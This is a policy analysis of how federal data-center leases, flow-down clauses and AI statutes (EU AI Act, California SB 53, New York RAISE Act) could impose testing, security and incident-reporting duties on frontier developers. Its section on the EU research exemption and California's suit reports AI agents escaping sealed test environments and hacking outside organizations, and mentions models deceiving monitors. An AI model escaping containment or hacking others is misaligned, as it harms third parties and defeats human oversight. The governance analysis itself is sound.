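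Under the rule of privity of contract, a contract binds only those who made it. If a lessee promises the government that an AI developer will let officials test its models, but the developer has promised nothing, the government has a claim against the lessee but not against the developer. The law now sometimes lets outsiders enforce promises made in their favor, but it still doesn't let the parties to a contract impose duties on outsiders.

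Property law lets a lease bind some companies that did not sign it. A company that takes over a whole lease usually takes on the promises tied to the land. A subtenant, who rents from the lessee, generally owes its promises to the lessee and not to the government. A customer who buys computing over a network has no interest in the land.

Under the Oak Ridge terms, the lessee cannot sublet without written approval, which the U.S. Department of Energy may withhold "for any justifiable reason". Officials could therefore refuse approval until the incoming developer signs a testing agreement with the government, but only if the developer's deal counts as a sublease. Renting an entire building would probably require approval, but a developer that bought the same computing from the lessee as a cloud service could argue that the deal was not a sublease.

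It's also unclear whether the foreign-influence rules reach a cloud customer. The ban on entities of concern applies to participants in the "Project", which the document defines as designing, financing, building, owning, operating and eventually removing the data center. The list doesn't include using the data center, so a Chinese company that rented chips there could claim not to be a participant. But the lessee must give notice of equipment changes under which an entity from a country of concern would have "physical or remote access" to any part of the equipment, and a cloud customer has remote access in the ordinary sense. The drafters may have been thinking of maintenance contractors, but an official could reasonably read the item to include cloud customers.

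The department asks bidders to describe the expected users of the computing, how long they have committed to stay, and what happens if one leaves. These questions appear under the heading "subscription and offtake", an energy-industry term for advance sales, and are mainly about whether the project will have paying customers. But officials might also learn the AI developer's name from the answers before they sign the lease, when they have the most power to ask the developer for something.

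### Flow-down clauses run the wrong way

Government buyers have a standard answer to privity, the flow-down clause. Nobody is bound without signing, but everyone in the chain signs something.

The Energy Department has recently used such a clause for AI. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to avoid what the order called "woke AI", and the White House budget office turned this into "Unbiased AI Principles". The department's 2026 clause on these principles reaches subcontractors at all tiers, according to Tillipman. The department treats compliance as material to winning a contract and getting paid, and a contractor that fails to comply may lose the contract. If an AI developer sells its model to a software reseller, which sells to another firm, which sells to the department, the developer's own sales agreement would include the clause. The developer would then have a duty about how its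 model behaves, even though it may never have dealt with the department directly.

An AI developer is a supplier when the government buys its software, but a customer when the government leases out land. A clause on "subcontractors at all tiers" applies to suppliers. In Appendix C at Oak Ridge, the only clause that expressly flows down to subcontractors is a ban on kickbacks, which defines a subcontractor as someone who furnishes supplies, equipment or services to the lessee or to a higher subcontractor. This covers the firms that pour the concrete and install the cooling, but not an AI developer that merely buys computing from the lessee. Copying the department's procurement clause into a lease would therefore bind the electricians but miss the developer, so the drafter would have to name subtenants, customers and end users at every level instead.

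Even with a correctly worded clause, a lessee would have less reason than a procurement contractor to pass government duties on to its tenant. Tillipman points out that contractors often pass these duties on to their suppliers without being told to, because they certify their own compliance and can face heavy penalties if a failure further down the supply chain makes the certificate false. A lessee mostly pays the government rather than billing it, so it has fewer such certificates to worry about. It may also have less bargaining power. A large contractor can often replace a supplier that rejects its terms, but a lessee building a gigawatt of computing capacity can't easily replace its only interested tenant, and its lenders will want the tenant more than the clause.

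### One testing duty, followed down the chain

Suppose an agency leases land to an investment firm, the firm rents finished buildings there to a cloud company, and the cloud company sells computing to an AI developer. If the agency wants any developer training a frontier model at the site to give CAISI access to the model 30 days before release, that duty has to pass through three contracts before it reaches the developer, the only party that can carry it out.

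The lease comes first, and the investment firm signing it has no model to hand over, so its lawyers will resist promising that CAISI will get access. They will offer instead to use reasonable efforts, or to include the access clause in the next contract. If the agency accepts this, the firm can meet its whole obligation by adding a paragraph to that contract, and it won't be in breach if CAISI never sees a model.

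At Oak Ridge, a bidder must show by the time it signs the lease that it has, or will have, the money for the whole project. Lenders tend to want a committed customer first, so the bidder may already have an outline agreement with the cloud company by then. If the agency adds the testing duty late in the negotiations, the cloud company has to agree to reopen that agreement, and it has no obvious reason to do so unless the project would otherwise fail.

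The duty can disappear less visibly through the contract between the cloud company and the developer. That contract may cover computing at many data centers and let the cloud company choose which ones to use. If the duty applies only to training at one particular site, whether it applies then depends on a scheduling decision that the developer may not even know about. The cloud company could also lawfully keep all frontier training off the federal site, in which case the duty would not apply to any of it.

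But suppose all three contracts carry the clause, and the developer releases a model without telling CAISI. The developer has breached its contract with the cloud company. The agency can complain to the investment firm, which can complain to the cloud company, which must then decide whether to sue or cut off one of its largest customers on behalf of an agency it has no contract with. The cloud company may not even know about the breach, since Heim and colleagues found that providers generally can't see whether a customer had a model evaluated. By then the developer may have copied the weights elsewhere and no longer need the site.

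A shorter chain of obligations would work better. The lease could require the lessee to keep out any frontier developer that has no current testing agreement with CAISI. The developer would then owe its duty directly to the government, and the lessee could do its part by checking a list before admitting a customer. The lessee would need to pass on only one requirement, that any cloud company operating on the site check the same list. This rule would fit the Oak Ridge terms, which already bar the lessee from using the property, or permitting others to use it, for any purpose the government has not expressly allowed.

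Many of the agreements already exist. Tillipman recounts that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing them in May 2026, and that CAISI has reported completing more than 40 assessments. Meta, which Epoch AI counts among the best-resourced developers, is not among these companies. A lease that required an agreement would give such a company a reason to sign one. But like the 2025 evaluation term, the lease would accept any signed agreement, even one that promised testers very little.

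### How much computing the leases could cover

The four projects in the table add up to roughly 6.8 gigawatts. The three gigawatts for Fort Bliss are the demand that Army officials gave to the local utility, while the one gigawatt for Dugway comes from Cleanview, which tracks planned data centers. Fort Bliss makes up 44% of the total, and if its negotiation collapsed, 3.8 gigawatts would remain. The total excludes Oak Ridge, the Air Force bases and the nine new Army installations, which might eventually add a good deal.

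Federal hosting terms also leave out some projects that sound federal. The Federal Permitting Dashboard lists a data center complex on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the Energy Department's Portsmouth site in Ohio. The developers need federal permits, but if all the buildings are on private land, there may be no federal lease that could include a safety duty. Some developers could get much of the benefit of being near a federal site without becoming the government's tenant.

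None of the 6.8 gigawatts adds to coverage yet. The Army expected the first computing at Fort Bliss in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027 and at Dugway two years later, and the Energy Department expects to complete Paducah in 2031. The planned capacity should therefore be compared with the country's total AI computing around 2031, which is unknown. The four sites would make up about 14% of a national total of 50 gigawatts, or about 7% of 100 gigawatts. These totals are illustrative, not forecasts. For leases to cover most American AI computing, the government would have to host several times what it has planned so far, or private construction would have to slow sharply.

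The share of models that hosting terms cover can differ from the hosted sites' share of computing. If two of the five best-resourced developers trained all their base models on hosted campuses, a testing duty that followed the model would reach two-fifths of those developers, even if the campuses held only a small part of the nation's chips. If the hosted sites only served finished models to customers, then regardless of their capacity, a duty limited to models trained on the site would cover none of those models.

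## What AI statutes require of developers

An AI statute puts its duties directly on the developer rather than through a chain of leases and cloud contracts. The main statutes on frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The first two were in force in December 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three require developers to manage and report serious risks, but none requires them to let a public body test each new model before release, which is the duty a government might most want to put in a lease.

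### Which developers and models the laws cover

The AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A foreign company becomes a provider once it offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained that model. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The Act has no revenue test, so a startup with a large enough model has the same duties as Google.

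California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by their computing, but a March 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

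These definitions easily cover a model trained partly on federal land and partly on a private campus, a case that was difficult to handle through lease terms. The operations at both sites count toward one total, regardless of who owns the land. A builder like Brookfield has no duties under these laws unless it develops models itself.

### What developers must do

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

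A voluntary code of practice details the Act's requirements. It gives companies two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for some other harms. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act. By contrast, a developer that declines to sign a testing agreement with CAISI has no general federal duty to let anyone test its models.

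California's *SB 53* relies heavily on publication. It requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and any outside involvement in them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that this report can form part of a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

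Some of the California duties begin before a model is released. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company might not have to report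 it under this provision. A landlord would probably want to know about the theft, and a single sentence in the lease could require the company to report it.

New York's amended law closely follows California's but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in that department will administer the law, and large developers must file a statement with the office that includes their ownership. The office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

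| Duty | Lease terms of Executive Order 14141 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing by a public body | Agreement to work with the AI Safety Institute on evaluations; no required access before release | No routine duty; the Commission can demand access and run its own evaluation | None; the developer assesses its own models | None; the developer assesses its own models |
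| Protection of weights | Standards that the government selects | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | The developer publishes and follows its own practices | Much the same as California |
| Incident reporting | No express duty | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Investor disclosure | Financing reports; officials can exclude an investor | None | None | Ownership statement; no power to exclude an investor |
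| Government access for its own use | National-security access at market rates or better | None; access is for evaluation | None | None |

The EU comes closest to public testing. The Commission can appoint independent experts, require access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed procedure, which took effect on August 10, 2026. But the Commission uses these powers to check compliance or investigate a risk, and a developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation. The 2025 lease terms were meant to create a more regular relationship with testers, but with much less compulsion.

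The lease terms on model weights were potentially stricter than the state laws, because California lets each company choose its own practices and then punishes a large developer that doesn't follow them. A company can therefore lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

### Penalties and enforcers

The AI Office can seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

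The state penalties are far smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is at most 0.2% of a liable company's yearly revenue. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU can also take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are "the height" of its powers. ComplianceHub, a guide for compliance staff, lists restriction and withdrawal among the Commission's tools. The disagreement stems partly from the wording of Article 93 of the Act, which lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or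 recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. A rich company could perhaps treat the fine as a cost of staying on the market, although it would be defying its regulator.

### Capable models below the computing threshold

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. These models would therefore stay below California's threshold even under its broad way of counting.

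Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. The word "most" suggests that at least one of its models exceeded the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the figure is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding it. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer, and it keeps that status when it releases smaller models.

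But the safety framework, the transparency report and the incident reports all concern frontier models, so the company's status does not bring those smaller models under the law. If a large developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, California would not require a transparency report for it, even if it were the best in the world at finding software flaws. From January, neither would New York. In the EU, the same model would be nine times over the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission could also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, a power that neither state law gives its officials.

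This could leave the state laws covering fewer models than their drafters expected. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If developers can advance the frontier with less computing, the number may be lower, and some models below the threshold will be just as dangerous as those above it. The public would still learn about many of them, because the leading developers publish system cards anyway, but the state could no longer punish a developer for failing to report on one.

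The 2025 lease terms handled this case better. Their definition of a frontier data center had no fixed computing threshold, so they would still have covered a site that used an efficient training method. A legislature could use the same definition, but companies would find it harder to know whether the law applies. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027.

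Finding a better measure than training compute is hard. Kaplan considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It can forecast the model's strength at that stage, but it doesn't reflect what the model later learns through reinforcement learning.

### The EU's exemption for research

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It is unclear how far the AI Act applies to such internal tests.

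Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers say this puts such tests beyond the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On their reading, a company's duty to assess and reduce a model's risks would begin only when it deployed the model, even if the model had already attacked someone.

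The exemption does not, however, cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company has reached the real world, even if nobody planned a test there. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. A developer could answer that a laboratory test does not become a real-world test because of an accident.

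Another reply is that a company can deploy a model without selling it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a developer that uses an unreleased model every day to write its own software is past the research stage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

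It is unclear how far the Act covers internal deployment because it treats AI systems and AI models differently. A company can put a system into service for its own use, but the duties on general-purpose models depend on someone placing the model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment and examines the objections. Both sides can cite the Act's preamble, which suggests that the model duties should not apply to some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

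The case for coverage seems strongest where a company already relies on the model in its daily work, and weakest where the model exists only as an experiment. That makes the OpenAI case difficult for the Commission, because an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report as quoted by Andrš. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the broad reading of the exemption is right.

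A lease can avoid this argument because its duties can begin when the tenant switches on the first chip. The 2025 evaluation term, for example, did not depend on a model's release. A landlord could go further and require tenants to run hacking tests only on isolated networks and to report any escape within hours. But a developer could avoid these terms by moving its riskiest tests to a private campus.

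Statutes can also cover training and internal use before a model is released. SB 53 applies to a company that has only started to train a frontier model, and its reports on internal use do not depend on release. The EU's problem comes from how its legislators drafted the exemption and the model duties, and they could amend both.

### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, MLex reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily,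 but the AI Office found them insufficient.

Stanciuc (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a theory that would put the research exemption in dispute.

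Officials with legal powers over AI developers have not always received information promptly. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog". Testers already working with a developer under a hosting agreement might have heard sooner if the agreement required the developer to tell them.

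### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the same attack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights the public shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes both claims and mentions none under SB 53.

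Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. The complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

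SB 53 may have been a poor fit for Bonta's allegations about OpenAI's safety practices. The attack caused no reported death or injury, so it would not count as a loss-of-control incident under that law. A claim that the models deceived OpenAI's monitors would raise harder questions about the test's purpose and the degree of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Bonta's allegations are broader.

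The older laws also offer different remedies. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of at most $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so Bonta would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Such an order could impose safety duties on a developer that has signed no lease and broken no AI statute, but it would require a trial or settlement and would bind only the company sued.

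### Federal preemption of the state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order itself cannot cancel a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

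In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AI legislation was still stalled in September, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. As of early December, no federal statute had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress preempted them without replacing them with federal duties, the federal government could still put safety terms in its leases.

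## Why a developer would accept the terms, and what happens after a breach

Unlike a statutory duty, a lease duty exists only if a company agrees to it. The government's leverage before signing therefore depends on how much better its site is than the company's alternatives. After signing, that leverage depends on what each side would lose if the lease ended.

### The acceptance inequality

A company will accept a duty only if the hosted site, minus the cost of the duty, is worth more to it than its best private alternative:

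*H* − *C* > *P*

Here *H* is the value of the federal site without the duty, *C* is the cost of the duty, and *P* is the value of the best private site. Rearranging gives *C* < *H* − *P*, so the duty must cost the company less than the federal site's advantage over the private one. Even an excellent federal site gives the government no leverage if the company has an equally good private one.

In this illustrative example, a company is choosing between a federal site and a private site that differ only in their opening dates and in a testing duty in the federal lease. The duty would cost the company $300 million in total, and each month of earlier operation is worth $200 million to it. If the federal site opens six months sooner, the head start is worth $1.2 billion, so the company signs the lease and is $900 million better off. If the federal site opens three months later, signing would leave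 the company $900 million worse off. The delay alone would account for $600 million of that, so the company would refuse the site even if the duty cost nothing.

The schedule matters much more here than the cost of compliance. Being three months late instead of six months early changes the result by $1.8 billion, six times the duty's $300 million cost. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, the duty would add less than 1% to the cost of a one-gigawatt site. A government that wants companies to accept safety duties should probably work harder on speeding up permits than on making the duties cheaper.

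### What a federal site is worth

The best evidence that a frontier developer wants such a site is OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it would take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). That is more than the 6.8 gigawatts planned at Paducah, Savannah River, Fort Bliss and Dugway combined. Builders expect to finish the campus in 2032. SB Energy (2026) says it will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

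Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) describes the campus as a mix of private land and cleaned-up land that the Energy Department controls at its Portsmouth site. The Federal Permitting Dashboard apparently lists the private part. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) refers to "leased land", but in late August the department was still working to complete and sign leases there, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. OpenAI's choice suggests that ordinary federal terms don't deter a frontier developer, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a testing duty as part of the lease.

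Federal land offers developers some fairly concrete advantages. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* explains that more than a decade of nuclear cleanup left Portsmouth with power lines and water that a builder would otherwise spend years arranging. The federal government is also willing to speed up permits. Its land may become more valuable as residents elsewhere turn against data centers. Cook reports an August 2026 poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

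But builders also face local opposition on federal land. Escobar wrote to the Army in May about El Paso residents' concerns over the Fort Bliss project's location, environmental effects and security. In Ohio, Pike County (2026) has published draft terms under which the developer would pay local bodies at least $3.3 billion, mostly over 15 years, if all 17 planned buildings go up and the related tax exemptions are approved. Much of this would replace taxes that the developer would otherwise owe. The county is asking for money in return for something the developer wants, and a federal landlord could ask for testing in roughly the same way.

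Federal sites also have drawbacks that reduce *H*. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* notes that the department offers its land "as is, where is", so the lessee takes it in its existing condition. Paducah is on the federal Superfund list of contaminated sites because of radioactive waste, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. The Perkins Coie lawyers also expect complex lease negotiations and doubt that builders can meet aggressive timetables without large exemptions from federal permitting. In another of the firm's articles, Doran and colleagues suggest that federal land might be too slow for an industry growing this fast.

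The department expects the development stage, before construction, to take six to 18 months. At the illustrative $200 million a month, that 12-month range is worth $2.4 billion, twice the value of the head start in the example. A bidder who can't tell which end of the range to expect will discount the site heavily.

Some of the delay would also occur on private land. The *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* attributes the project's environmental review to an Army Corps of Engineers permit, which builders can need on private property too. Only the extra delay on federal land weakens the government's position.

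A bidder may also wait and get nothing. Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge by December 1, 2025. Nearly nine months later, a department spokesman told Pounds that it was rejecting them for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. So the Oak Ridge terms, the most detailed on public record, may never become a lease.

### The private alternative

Large developers rarely depend on a single site. Oracle and OpenAI are building a campus near Fort Bliss, in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, according to The Texas Tribune. The target for the Army's own site is only about 100 megawatts of computing in 2027. A developer that already has computing on the way elsewhere can wait, or reject a host's terms if they are too demanding.

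State and local governments compete by offering tax breaks. Pike County's draft, for example, would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. Foreign governments can compete too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) names Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with cheap industrial energy and plenty of generating capacity. A federal landlord can't do much about these offers, and each good one raises *P*.

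Part of the PORTS-Pike campus is on private land. If the safety duties covered only the buildings on federal land, OpenAI could do its frontier training in the other buildings.

### Which duties a good site can buy

Developers would accept security duties most readily, because they already have reason to protect their model weights. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is skeptical of using computing as the basis for broad domestic rules. But he calls a narrower trade "eminently achievable", in which the government eases federal permitting for large computing clusters in return for strict cybersecurity. The permit raises *H*, and the developer would have spent part of the security money anyway.

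Access for testers should also add little to *C* for companies that already have agreements with CAISI, if the lease repeats the commitments in those agreements. These companies have worked out how to share a model safely.

A right to delay a release is much more expensive. Suppose, again for illustration, that a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion and there is a one-in-five chance that officials will hold any new model back for two months. The expected cost is $400 million per model. The company in the earlier example had $900 million to spare after paying for the testing duty, so it would be $100 million ahead after two releases and would lose money on the lease after a third. The developer gains from the early opening only once, but it faces the risk of delay at every release, and OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years.

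Officials could make the right less burdensome for developers by capping each delay at, say, two weeks, or by letting the right expire after a few years. A statute has an advantage here because it can make every developer wait for the same tests, and a delay harms a developer much less when its rivals face it too.

A developer could plausibly accept lease terms that require better security and access for testers, and perhaps a short waiting period before release. I would not expect it to accept an open-ended veto over releases unless the federal site were far better than any alternative.

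### Scarce computing as a reward for oversight

Belfield proposes a stronger incentive, which is access to the most advanced AI chips. These are in short supply, so governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of them only if they submitted to oversight. The duties would grow in stages. A developer would start by notifying the government before a frontier training run and might later need approval for it. Security rules would tighten, and auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centers were being used. Eventually regulators could use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model.

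Belfield's scheme lowers *P*, whereas a lease raises *H* by offering a better site. Under the scheme, a company that refused oversight could not assemble enough chips anywhere. Its only alternative would be to give up frontier training, so it might accept even a release veto. But a government can create this situation only by controlling large chip purchases across the whole country, which takes general legal powers and makes the scheme closer to a license than to a lease.

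It also works only while computing is scarce and the government controls much of it. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. In 2025 Ball estimated that algorithmic efficiency was already improving by around 400% a year, and he expected any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a company without privileged access to chips would still reach the same capability, but later.

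I don't think this makes computing a worthless reward. OpenAI would hardly commit to 8 gigawatts for 20 years if it thought computing would soon be plentiful. The bigger problem for hosting is that the American government doesn't control the supply of chips. It is offering land, while the chips in Ohio will come from Nvidia, which can also sell them to customers on private land. Ball adds that governments have so far used controls on computing to hold back adversaries, and that it would be senseless to hold back the domestic economy in the same way.

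Ball would reward developers with legal protection. If a developer opted in to oversight by a government-authorized private body, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. One practice he wants to encourage is giving models to the government for national-security testing before release. The protection would cover all of a developer's models, wherever it trained them, so it might persuade developers to accept wider duties than hosting at a single site could. But it would require a statute, and it would shift some of the losses from misuse onto the victims.

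### Leverage after signing

A tenant's bargaining position weakens once it has built on the site. About $14 billion of Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt pays for things other than computing hardware. A tenant can remove its chips but must leave behind the buildings and most of the power equipment. This creates what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it can't move and the other can then press it for better terms. Tenants and their lenders can foresee this, so they will ask for limits on eviction before they commit money. A landlord that insists on broad powers to evict makes its site less valuable and has less room to ask for other duties.

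Ending a land lease over a developer's breach may hurt the data center's owner more than the developer. At PORTS-Pike, OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. SB Energy therefore carries much of the early risk, and Nvidia's credit backs the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI withheld a model from testers and the government ended the lease in response, SB Energy would lose its buildings. OpenAI would lose computing it badly wants, but it could continue at its other sites. The threat would influence OpenAI only if SB Energy's own contract let it suspend a tenant that broke the testing rules.

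The government may also need the data center. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army will use its share of the computing at Fort Bliss and Dugway for AI weapons systems and decision-making. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the two centers "a critical resource", according to the U.S. Army. At the nine bases offered in November, the tenant's power plant would keep the base running during a long blackout. If the Army evicted such a tenant over a testing dispute, it would cut off its own computing and possibly its backup power. I doubt that a tenant would take a threat of eviction seriously.

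The Energy Department can threaten more credibly because none of its four solicitations included a purchase of goods or services by the department, according to Perkins Coie. Local governments would still resist closing the buildings. Under Pike County's draft, local bodies would receive about $92 million a year in property-tax replacement payments once all 17 buildings were operating.

Recent experience with other federal leases suggests that removing a tenant can be expensive, even for a government that wants it gone. Latitude Media reports that since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up their leases. State attorneys general and members of Congress dispute the department's authority to do so. The department was buying out the leases rather than punishing a breach, so the comparison is only partial.

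Withholding the next piece of land is a more believable threat than eviction. Developers build large campuses in phases, and a lease could make each new phase conditional on a clean testing record. The government would keep the computing it already had, while the tenant would lose growth it had planned for. This works well early on, as at Fort Bliss, where 100 megawatts of a planned three gigawatts are running, but once the site is full, officials have nothing left to withhold. A lease could also let the government terminate for its own convenience or step in and run the site, but lenders would probably dislike those powers even more than eviction for breach.

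### Remedies for a late report and for a serious breach

The first example is a small breach. A lease requires evaluation results to reach CAISI 30 days before a model's release, and they arrive three weeks late. The table compares what officials could do under the lease with what they could do under a statute imposing the same duty.

| Remedy | What it does | Fit for a late report |
|---|---|---|
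| Cure notice | Demands in writing that the tenant fix the breach by a deadline | Good first step |
| Damages | Compensate the government for its loss | Weak, because the loss is hard to prove |
| Termination | Ends the lease | Far too severe |
| False Claims Act | Punishes knowingly false claims and statements involving government money | None, unless someone lied |
| Statutory fine | Punishes the developer directly | Reasonable, if officials think the case worth bringing |
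| Injunction | Orders the developer to act or stop, through a court | Useful only if the developer keeps refusing |

If a safety report is still overdue after a cure notice, and the lease has no specially drafted remedies, officials must choose between damages that may be close to zero and an eviction that nobody expects to happen. The usual solution is to write into the lease a sum the developer owes for each day of delay. At $100,000 a day, a report three weeks late would cost the developer $2.1 million, more than California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But American courts generally enforce such sums only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment, and the public's loss from a late safety report is hard to estimate.

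A rent discount for tenants that report on time might avoid most of this difficulty. The tenant would certify each year that it had met the testing terms and pay full rent if it had not. Officials wouldn't have to prove a loss or go to court to collect a penalty.

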